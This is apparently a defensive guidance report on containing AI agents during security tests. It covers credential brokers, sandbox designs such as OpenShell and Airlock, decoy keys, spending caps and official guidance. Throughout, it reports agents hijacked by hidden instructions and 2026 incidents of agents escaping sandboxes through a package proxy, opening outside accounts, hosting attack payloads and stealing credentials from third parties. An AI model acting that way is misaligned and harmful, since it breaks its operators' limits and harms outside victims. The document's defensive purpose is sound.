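An attacker who can't steal the key can still use it through the broker. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) attacked four personal assistants, including NVIDIA's NemoClaw, which runs an assistant in a sandbox behind a filtering gateway. They failed to read NemoClaw's environment variables or collect its credentials, but they got all four assistants to message people the assistants had no authority to contact.

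A request that only reads data can also do harm. In UK AISI's experiment on what a sandboxed agent can learn, the agent could at first reach only internal proxies for model APIs. A single call returned the names of more than a thousand fine-tuned models, and the agent used them to work out an accurate timeline of the institute's research. The tester should therefore allow only specific actions, such as asking the chosen model for a reply, instead of everything a service offers.

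A service may also repeat the key in its reply, for example on a debugging page that displays the request. The broker can remove a plain copy, but an encoded one may get past it, as it would in a log. Tying each key to one service at least stops the agent from making the broker send the key to a public site that echoes requests. The Corvic probes try three such sites.

Request signing gives better protection where a service supports it. The broker uses the secret to calculate a signature for each request and sends the signature instead of the secret, so the service can't echo the secret back. An attacker who obtains the signature may be able to repeat that request for a short time, but can't sign a different one.

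The worst failure is an attacker taking over the broker, because the broker holds the real keys. A broker shared by hundreds of runs becomes the same kind of target as OpenAI's package proxy. Each run can instead have its own small broker, holding only that run's credentials, in a separate virtual machine. The worker should have no access to the interface the tester uses to change the broker's rules.

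Even so, a broker is clearly better than putting the key in the worker. The attacker can use the key only during the run and only for allowed actions. If the agent gets around the network rules, it reaches the internet without the key.

### OpenShell, Inspect and Airlock

OpenShell is NVIDIA's software for running agents under fixed rules. NVIDIA's *Providers* explains that the agent gets placeholders, which a proxy replaces with real keys only after two separate checks. The network rules must allow the program to contact the destination, and the credential must be tied to the same host, port and path. Even if a tester allows uploads to another site, the agent can't send a GitHub token there. OpenShell rejects the request and records a security finding that omits the secret. It also rejects expired or unknown placeholders.

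OpenShell doesn't alter the content of replies, so if a server repeated a key in its reply, the agent would see it. OpenShell can substitute keys only in web requests that it can read. Substitution wouldn't work with the email tool in *LivePI* (2026), a set of tests for hidden instructions, because that tool uses the mail protocols IMAP and SMTP. A team with such a tool needs a mail provider with a web interface, or a separate mail program that holds the password.

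Testers should also check where OpenShell gets its keys, because one of its commands copies a key from the tester's own environment. In the older of OpenShell's two modes, starting a well-known coding agent copies the key automatically if the tester hasn't set one up. The agent can't read the tester's personal key, but it can use it to spend the tester's money.

Inspect solves the narrower problem of letting an agent inside the sandbox call its model without access to the model key. UK AISI's *Agent Bridge* describes a proxy in the sandbox that passes the agent's requests to the main Inspect process, which holds the key. The proxy discards any login headers from the agent. It serves only models the tester has chosen, so the agent can't use the key to call a more expensive one.

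It also withholds web search and code execution that run on the model provider's servers, because an agent could use them to get online from a sandbox with no network. But most of the ready-made coding agents in a companion package turn web search back on by default, so a tester who wants to keep the agent offline has to turn it off.

Any program in the sandbox, including a hostile one that the agent has downloaded, can call the proxy and run up the bill. The proxy does not protect keys that the tester puts in the sandbox for other services. Inspect has a second bridge for agents that run inside its main process, but UK AISI warns against using it with a model that may try to get around controls.

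The mailbox token can stay outside the sandbox too if the tester offers the mail tool through Inspect. The tool then runs on the host, once for each call the model proposes, with exactly the proposed arguments. A program in the sandbox can't call the tool directly, though it could still prompt the model to propose the call. This setup also puts the mail tool back in the orchestrator, so the tool has to be simple and limited to the test mailbox.

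Both systems depend on software on the host to keep the agent away from the keys. OpenAI's agents took over host machines in July, so *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) assumes this barrier will fail. The design, from Imperial College London and Microsoft, uses two virtual machines whose memory the processor protects even from the host. One runs the agent, and the other runs OpenShell's controls, holds the real credentials and handles all the agent's network and file access.

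An agent that takes over its own virtual machine finds only fake credentials there. It can have the second machine use a real one, but only for requests that the rules allow. Even if it also takes over the host, it can't read the second machine's memory. An attacker who takes over the second machine gets the keys but can't erase earlier log entries, because Airlock sends its log to an outside ledger that nobody can rewrite. Airlock's guarantees don't cover misuse of a permitted service or physical attacks on the hardware.

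Abdollahi and colleagues compared Airlock with running the agent and OpenShell in one protected virtual machine:

| Measurement | Cost of Airlock |
|---|---|
| Ordinary file access | Up to 14% |
| Small writes, each forced to disk | 35% lower throughput, and 2.5 times the usual delay |
| Delay for a very short message | 12% less than before |
| Delay for a 256-kilobyte message | 118% more |
| Network bandwidth | 51–70% lower |
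| Average time for 12 agent tasks | 7% longer (91.4 seconds instead of 85.7) |

Overall, the researchers found that file performance and small-message delay worsened by less than 15%, while bandwidth fell by half or more. The tasks slowed much less than the network because the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. Turning on the outside log added another 4%, since each new encrypted connection waits for its log entry. Tests that move large files would slow down more.

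These figures are approximate because no commercial processor yet has the Arm features that Airlock needs, so the researchers emulated them on a small development board. They measured Airlock's speed but assessed its security only by analyzing the design. For now, a team that expects its agent to break out of a virtual machine can get part of the benefit by running the broker on a separate physical machine.

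| System | Keys it covers | What the agent has | What could expose the real key |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenShell | Keys for web services | A placeholder | An echoed key, or control of the host |
| Inspect's sandbox proxy | The model key | The address of a local proxy | Control of the tester's machine |
| Airlock | Keys for web services | A fake key | An echoed key, or control of the second virtual machine |

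### Accounts and keys made for the test

An agent can misuse a key it never sees, so the account behind the key should contain little worth attacking. In *LivePI*, for example, live accounts let the agent send email to anyone and transfer cryptocurrency, and the machine's firewall allowed all outgoing connections.

A simulated service removes most of this risk. *Claw-Eval* (2026) runs mock email, calendar and customer-record services outside the sandbox. Each one keeps its own log of requests, so the scorer doesn't have to rely on the agent's report of what it did. If the test needs a real service, the team should open a separate account that has no access to the company's address book, files or payment cards. Setting up the machine, logging and accounts for one test in *Open-World Evaluations* took about eight hours and $50 in model fees.

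The account's key should allow only what the test needs. Letting the email assistant read mail and save drafts may be enough to test whether it obeys hidden instructions, because a draft to the attacker's address shows that the attack worked. AWS advises against shared or long-lived credentials in security tests because they can end up in logs and reports. It recommends keeping test credentials in a secrets manager and replacing them after each round of testing.

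When an agent delegates work to other agents, each should get a token with fewer permissions than the delegating agent's. The broker in *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) issues signed tokens that can be restricted further but never loosened. Each token works only for its intended holder, so a thief can't use it. In the researchers' own trial, the broker blocked four types of attack that succeeded without it, including token theft. The trial was small, but the checks are simple and don't depend on a model's judgement.

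A short lifetime limits how long a stolen key is useful. Some tests run for more than a day, so the broker has to renew the key as it expires. OpenShell can do this with a long-lived secret that never enters the sandbox. Renewal protects against a thief who copies the key and uses it elsewhere, but not against an attacker who controls the worker, because the broker will keep renewing the key until somebody ends the run.

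Each run should have its own credential, to avoid the problems OpenAI had with a shared one. The harness should revoke the credential when the run ends, and a separate process should revoke it if the harness crashes. Some services accept a signed token until it expires without checking for revocation, which is another reason to keep lifetimes short.

A spending cap limits the cost of misuse in the meantime. UK AISI's engineering playbook describes a layer between researchers and model providers that helps control costs and provides a record for audits. A provider's own cap may take effect late if the provider updates its spending totals only every few minutes. The broker can enforce the cap sooner by estimating each request's maximum cost and refusing any request that could exceed the remaining budget.

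### The largest loss from a stolen key

Suppose an attacker copies a model key as soon as the tester creates it. The provider's rate limits allow $200 of use an hour, the attacker uses all of it, and nobody notices before the key expires. These are round figures for illustration. The largest loss is the smaller of two amounts:

largest loss = min(spending cap, $200 × hours until the key expires)

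An unrestricted key that lasts 30 days, or 720 hours, could cost $144,000. A one-hour key with a $20 cap could cost $20, which is 7,200 times less. Changing the lifetime and the cap separately shows how much each contributes:

| Lifetime | No cap | $20 cap on the key's total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $144,000 | $20 |
| 1 hour | $200 | $20 |

A working cap limits the bill whatever the key's lifetime. The short lifetime matters if the cap fails or responds late. If the provider's totals lagged by ten minutes, the attacker could spend about $33 beyond the cap, for a total of $53. If the cap failed completely, the one-hour key would still limit the loss to $200.

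Noticing the theft early helps, but less than either limit. If the team revoked the unrestricted key after a day, the loss would still be $4,800. Caps also add up across runs, so an attacker who took over a broker holding 100 of the small keys could spend $2,000, or more if the broker could create new keys.

The calculation covers only the bill for model use. The spending cap and the key's short lifetime limit that bill, but they don't protect the stored files or private models that an unrestricted key might also expose. Even if the key lasts only an hour, an attacker copying 10 megabytes a second could take a one-gigabyte mailbox in less than two minutes. Testers can protect the data by giving the key narrow permissions and using an invented mailbox.

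### Decoy credentials

A tester who removes every real key from the worker can no longer see whether the agent would have leaked one. Testers can measure this safely with decoy credentials, also called honeytokens or canary credentials, which are fake keys that give access to nothing. If a decoy is used, or appears anywhere other than where the tester hid it, the tester knows it has leaked.

For the email test, the tester might put one decoy in an environment variable, another in a settings file and a third in an old message. Each decoy is different and changes with every run, so a leaked one identifies both the run and the place it came from. The harness then searches the agent's replies, tool calls and outgoing traffic for decoys the agent has passed on. The tester can also run a small service that accepts login attempts and raises an alarm when somebody tries to use a decoy.

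*Caught in the Act(ivation)* (2026) describes a setup in which the software that runs the tools holds the real credentials, and the text the model reads contains only decoys. The tools still work, and an attacker who gets the model to reveal a key receives a decoy.

An alert from a decoy can also trigger action against the specific client that set it off, as in *Optional Traps* (2026). The researchers also measure the effect on a legitimate client that shares the system, a sensible precaution because an automatic response can cut off the wrong user. They use ordinary fake keys without hidden instructions, so the defence doesn't depend on how a particular model reacts to them.

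If the tester finds no leaked decoys, the agent may never have looked where they were hidden, may have recognised them as fake, or may have encoded one in a form that the search missed. An attacker may also have copied a decoy but not tried it yet. The search may also cover too little. *Caught in the Act(ivation)* leaves out keys that an agent passes to its tools, but a hijacked email assistant would probably leak a key that way, by sending it in a message.

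Even a perfect search leaves statistical uncertainty. If an agent leaks no decoys in 60 independent runs, the true rate could still be as high as 4.9%, at the usual 95% confidence level:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If the search catches only half the leaks, the upper limit roughly doubles to 9.7%. Both figures apply only to the attacks the tester tried. Before relying on a test that detects no leaks, the tester should deliberately leak a decoy through each channel, including a tool call, and confirm that the alarm goes off.

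## What published guidance asks of testers

Testers can compare their harness with several published sets of recommendations, nearly all of them voluntary. Before July 2026, most of this guidance came from evaluators who wanted accurate scores or from companies that wanted to keep tests away from their live systems. Governments did not publish advice covering every stage of an escape, from preventing it to warning the victims, until after that summer's incidents.

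### Law and advice

The closest binding rules deal with who evaluates a model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites two. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers that choose to sign it to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish their approach to outside risk assessment and to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. Neither covers how to isolate a test or handle keys. Both could lead to more testing on outside machines, where the developer can't see the network.

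The US government has also encouraged more testing. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed a voluntary framework for these tests in early August, weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

A developer can make voluntary guidance binding on a contractor by writing it into the contract. This works only if the guidance is specific enough for someone else to check whether the contractor followed it, and much of the older guidance isn't.

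### What the main documents cover

UK AISI published a sandboxing protocol in August 2025 that classifies isolation by the agent's tools, host protection and network access. Senior staff and technical leads decide case by case how much of each a test needs.

AWS writes for companies that red team their own agents, and its main concern is protecting their production systems. It warns that an agent under attack will actually send the email requested in a payload, and that payloads can stay in a live agent's memory and affect real users later. It recommends separate test agents, simulated services and a written scope with explicit exclusions. AWS rates the risk of skipping these precautions as "Medium", which looks low given what happened in the summer of 2026.

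Two other documents are mainly about measuring models accurately. One is CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, from December 2025. The other is *Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU. *Best Practice* excludes red teaming and agent evaluations, although the network thinks many of its practices also suit agents. AISI announced the document on 23 July 2026 in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack on Hugging Face.

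For advice on configuring sandboxes, the network refers readers to several works, including NIST AI 800-2, from the US standards agency. CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes NIST AI 800-2 as a draft for voluntary use, open for comment until 31 March 2026. In July the network still cited the first public draft. NIST wants to make benchmark results valid, transparent and reproducible, so testers shouldn't treat the draft as a containment standard.

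The fullest guidance is NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (October 2026), which lists ten practices, from technical controls to public reporting. NSA and CISA are US security agencies, and "super intelligence" is the term the US government now prefers for AI. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, calls the document the federal government's most detailed guidance on securing sandboxes for model tests.

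The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's electronic intelligence and cybersecurity agency, followed on 12 November with *Securing AI testing environments*. ASD wrote it for tests in which the agent can run code or use tools, credentials or networks, and for tests with reduced safeguards. The guidance is the closest match to the problem of a dangerous harness because ASD treats the harness, including its monitoring and supporting infrastructure, as something to secure.

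In this comparison, a dash means that the main recommendations don't cover the point.

| Guidance | Network | Credentials | Logs | Tester's machine | Stopping a run | Notice to outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI, 2025 | Choose a level of isolation | – | – | Choose a level of isolation | – | – |
| AWS | Separate tests from production | Keep in a vault; replace after each round | Keep, and review after each test | – | – | – |
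| CAISI, 2025 | Coding tests offline; hacking tests get packages and approved sites | – | Review for cheating | – | – | – |
| International Network, July 2026 | Off where not essential | – | Keep in full | Sandbox the agent's code | – | – |
| NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026 | Strict allowlist and monitored gateway | Give only the access a task needs | Collect, keep and analyse | Single-use infrastructure | Build fast ways to stop agents | Tell affected parties, government and the public |
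| ASD, November 2026 | Analyse how agents could misuse access | Short-lived and quick to revoke | Monitor the test | Contain the agent | Let operators stop tests; rehearse it | Plan the incident response |

### Gaps in the advice

A tester could have followed some of the earlier network rules and still had an agent escape. CAISI lets agents in hacking tests install packages and visit approved sites. OpenAI's ExploitGym containers allowed even less access, and the agents still got out through the package proxy. CAISI adopted its rule to stop agents from looking up answers, and the rule is better suited to that than to containing them.

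The International Network's advice depends on what the tester considers "essential". Britain belongs to the network, yet two days after the document came out, UK AISI started the cyber test in which it had deliberately left internet access on. Under a stricter default, its staff would have had to justify that choice. The October guidance is closer to that, since it recommends a strict allowlist "where possible" and tells testers to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the set-up.

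On credentials, AWS gives sound advice about storage, but a vault doesn't protect a key once the harness has put it in the worker.

The International Network wants evaluators to keep every input, output and interaction with the environment, plus the records of any model that acts as judge. CAISI encourages evaluators to share transcripts so that others can check the results. From other evaluators' published transcripts, CAISI discovered that their agents ran SWE-bench Verified offline, while its own had internet access. Neither body explains how to remove secrets from transcripts before sharing them, so a team that followed both could publish any key its agent had printed.

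The International Network also discusses scoring at length, but only in terms of accuracy. It doesn't warn evaluators that a scorer running on their own machine may execute hostile code from an agent's answer.

Before October, none of these documents dealt with stopping a run. The US agencies now recommend fast ways to block or end an agent's activity, and a written policy that software can enforce automatically. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. That makes sense for restarting, when there is time to study the risks, but it could delay a pause if staff think they have to wait for an executive. OpenAI's on-call staff let the ExploitGym run continue in June. A rule that anyone on duty may stop a run but only a senior person may restart it would have made it easier for them to be cautious.

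ASD advises rehearsing a shutdown, which takes little effort but is easy to neglect. In the email test, stopping the assistant's container doesn't stop a mail tool that runs in the orchestrator. A tester could discover this in a rehearsal by queuing a message to a test account, pressing stop and checking whether the message still arrives.

The US agencies also warn against relying only on AI systems to watch other AI systems. According to Johnson, Chris Painter, METR's president, told Congress in October that frontier companies had come to rely almost entirely on AI monitoring because their tests produce too much data for people to read. Adding human reviewers can't close the gap between the data produced and what people can read, but simple rules enforced by a gateway can reduce it.

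### Hijacked agents and the US definition

The October guidance fits the July incidents better than it fits ordinary red teaming. NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one where an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that breach its operator's limits, and they count an attacker's hidden instructions as instructions. So if the email assistant obeys a payload and forwards it to a stranger, the event is not primarily a control incident, though it may still be an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

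The agencies distinguish a hijacked agent from one that oversteps on its own because the two need different fixes. But an outsider who received the payload needs the same warning in both cases. A red team that adopts these practices should therefore base its duty to notify on what happened to the outsider, regardless of who instructed the agent.

The agencies' definition of a near-miss is more useful to red teams because it covers events that caused no incident but created a foreseeable risk of one. An open internet connection that a probe finds before the run would count, even if no agent used it. The agencies recommend setting criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents, which would give a contractor a reason to report such a connection to its client instead of quietly closing it.

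The guidance is mainly for organisations that run highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. A small team testing an office assistant won't need all of it, but can use the allowlist, the clear statement of scope and the means of stopping a run.

### Who does what in a shared test

UK AISI tested on its own machines and caught its incident within three days, though with some luck. The fault in the tests that Irregular, a contractor, shared with its customers lasted about half a year. When responsibility is divided, each party can easily assume another has checked.

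Siddik recommends settling before a run who will pause it, who will escalate a problem and who will notify others. The sensible choice depends on what each party can see and control:

| Task | Laboratory | Contractor | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm isolation | Checks the probe results before releasing the model | Probes every path out | Supplies working network controls |
| Watch the run | Reads the model's output and tool calls | Watches traffic from outside the worker | Passes on complaints from outsiders |
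| Stop the run | Cuts off access to the model | Cuts the network and freezes the machines | Suspends the account if the others fail |
| Notify victims | Sends the notice, unless the contract names someone else | Supplies network logs, and sends the notice if the laboratory misses the deadline | Helps to identify and reach customers it hosts |

The laboratory should see the contractor's evidence that the network is closed, including the probe results, and not just accept the contractor's word. If it can't get the evidence, it can withhold the model.

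The laboratory and the contractor each need the power to stop a run, because each can stop something the other can't. Cutting off the model prevents the agent from making new decisions, but a program it has already started keeps running. Cutting the network stops that program from reaching outsiders, unless it is already on somebody else's machine. Neither party should need the other's permission, since wrongly stopping a test does little harm compared with another hour of attacks.

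The cloud provider has the smallest role because it usually can't tell an approved attack from a real one. AWS advises customers to set the network and access rules themselves and keep the logs in their own accounts. A contractor that rents machines therefore can't assume the provider will notice an open connection.

If a government institute runs the test, it can take on the duties in the contractor's column, but the developer still needs a say in the test conditions. The review of outside testing that OpenAI promised in August also covers how the company agrees on scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards.

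### Permission belongs to the system's owner

A client can authorise an attack only on systems it has the right to control. NIST, NSA and CISA quote a US statute that defines a security incident partly by whether it happens "without lawful authority", and give an agent's unauthorised break-in to a third party's system as an example of such an incident. Under Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access to a computer's data is unauthorised unless the person is entitled to control that access or has consent from somebody who is.

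With Irregular's agreement, Anthropic could therefore authorise its models to attack Irregular's fictional company, but neither could authorise an attack on a real company with a similar name. In the email test, the employer can let the red team attack its assistant and its test mailbox, but it can't consent for the mail provider or for the people who write to that mailbox.

Permission to use the internet doesn't cover everything an agent can do there. OpenAI reports that in UK AISI's test, GPT-5.6 Sol opened accounts with outside networking companies and used a public service to make a server holding attack payloads reachable from the internet. The set-up didn't work, and nobody seems to have contacted the server. UK AISI still classed these actions as unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the range and weren't needed for the task.

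The package that Mythos 5 published is a less straightforward case, because the 15 affected systems fetched it themselves. Lowenstein Sandler distinguishes this from an attack in which an agent moves from one machine to another, since the model neither reached those systems nor had information about them. But the owners did not consent to the theft of their credentials by installing a package to inspect it.

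A tester who gains access without permission commits the basic offence in the British act only if they know the access is unauthorised, and a tester who believes the network is closed may not know this. Civil claims follow different rules. It is unclear how the law should divide responsibility between the company that built the model and the one that ran it. Martin reported in August that significant questions about liability and disclosure remained unanswered.

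### Telling the people affected

Victims may learn of an incident only from the tester. Lowenstein Sandler observes that whoever caused the incident held the main evidence and reviewed it only after an unrelated event. Hugging Face detected the intrusion into its own systems, so the firm is wrong to say that the affected companies did not identify the activity themselves, but its description fits Anthropic's cases.

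The firm advises companies to check whether their contracts with model providers, evaluation contractors and sandbox platforms require notice of an incident that spreads to them. This helps only customers of those firms. A company whose name happens to resemble a fictional one has no contract with anyone involved, so only a law or the tester's own policy can ensure that it gets a warning.

A tester can write a notification policy in advance. It should name the person who sends the notice and set a deadline counted from when the team has good reason to suspect harm, even if the investigation is unfinished. The first notice can give just the time of the activity, the addresses it came from, the credentials the agent may have seen and whom to call. The victim can then replace its keys while the tester reads the rest of the transcripts.

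Testers and developers also need to notify each other. UK AISI contained its incident on 28 July but told OpenAI about the OpenAI model's role on 3 August, a day before both organisations published. The delay is understandable because reviewing 122 runs takes time. An earlier warning that named only the model and the type of behaviour would have let OpenAI start checking its other outside tests.

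In Irregular's case, Constantin counts seven weeks between the contractor's warnings to the four developers and the last public confirmation. If Irregular had published a technical description as soon as it closed the connection, without naming any victim, other customers and contractors could have checked for the fault sooner.

NIST, NSA and CISA also recommend a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. Outsiders can use it only if they know whose agent is attacking them. Testers can help by registering their outgoing IP addresses under their own name with a contact for complaints. This wouldn't have helped Hugging Face much, because OpenAI's agents attacked from another company's customer account.

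### Promises and publications since August

UK AISI reports that it has made the changes it promised before resuming its riskiest cyber tests, with support from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. These changes apply to its own tests.

AISI's work on standards for others is at an earlier stage. Its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) is a plan to develop practices with companies and other governments, which could later inform formal standards. The plan follows the prime minister's commitment in September to work towards standards for secure AI development. AISI is not seeking to impose requirements on developers.

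OpenAI promised on 4 August to bring together national institutes, evaluators and other developers within weeks to strengthen shared practices. The detailed account it published in October, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, covers its own systems. OpenAI built offline environments and had its strongest models attack them, and the models found ways out of hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet. This is useful evidence for other testers that a virtual machine shouldn't be the only barrier, but it isn't a standard they have agreed to follow.

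OpenAI also announced in August that Irregular was preparing a white paper on containing cyber tests. Irregular does not appear to have published it by early December. The short explanation its chief executive gave in November, as reported by EconoTimes, does not describe the checks that would have found the fault.

In the United States, the October practices and the White House framework are both voluntary. Johnson also points to a bill that would create a federal body to investigate hacks by AI. That body could compare records from a laboratory, a contractor and a victim, which no single company can do now.

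The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Charnock and colleagues describe two earlier trials. In March, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. The later review at OpenAI was more constrained because the reviewers could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data.

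Charnock and colleagues want such assessments to run continuously, with public reports at least quarterly. If a developer left serious concerns unresolved, they would go to its board and, if that failed, to a government body. Johnson quotes critics who object that Anthropic and OpenAI already rely too heavily on a few small research groups, and who would prefer established security firms. A mixed team could meet that objection, since the work requires expertise in both models and networks.

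An evaluator with access to Anthropic's offices could have read the prompt that described an offline exercise, but would have needed Irregular's cooperation to test the network and find the contractor's mistake. Agreements for these assessments should therefore cover contractors' test environments as well as the developer's own.
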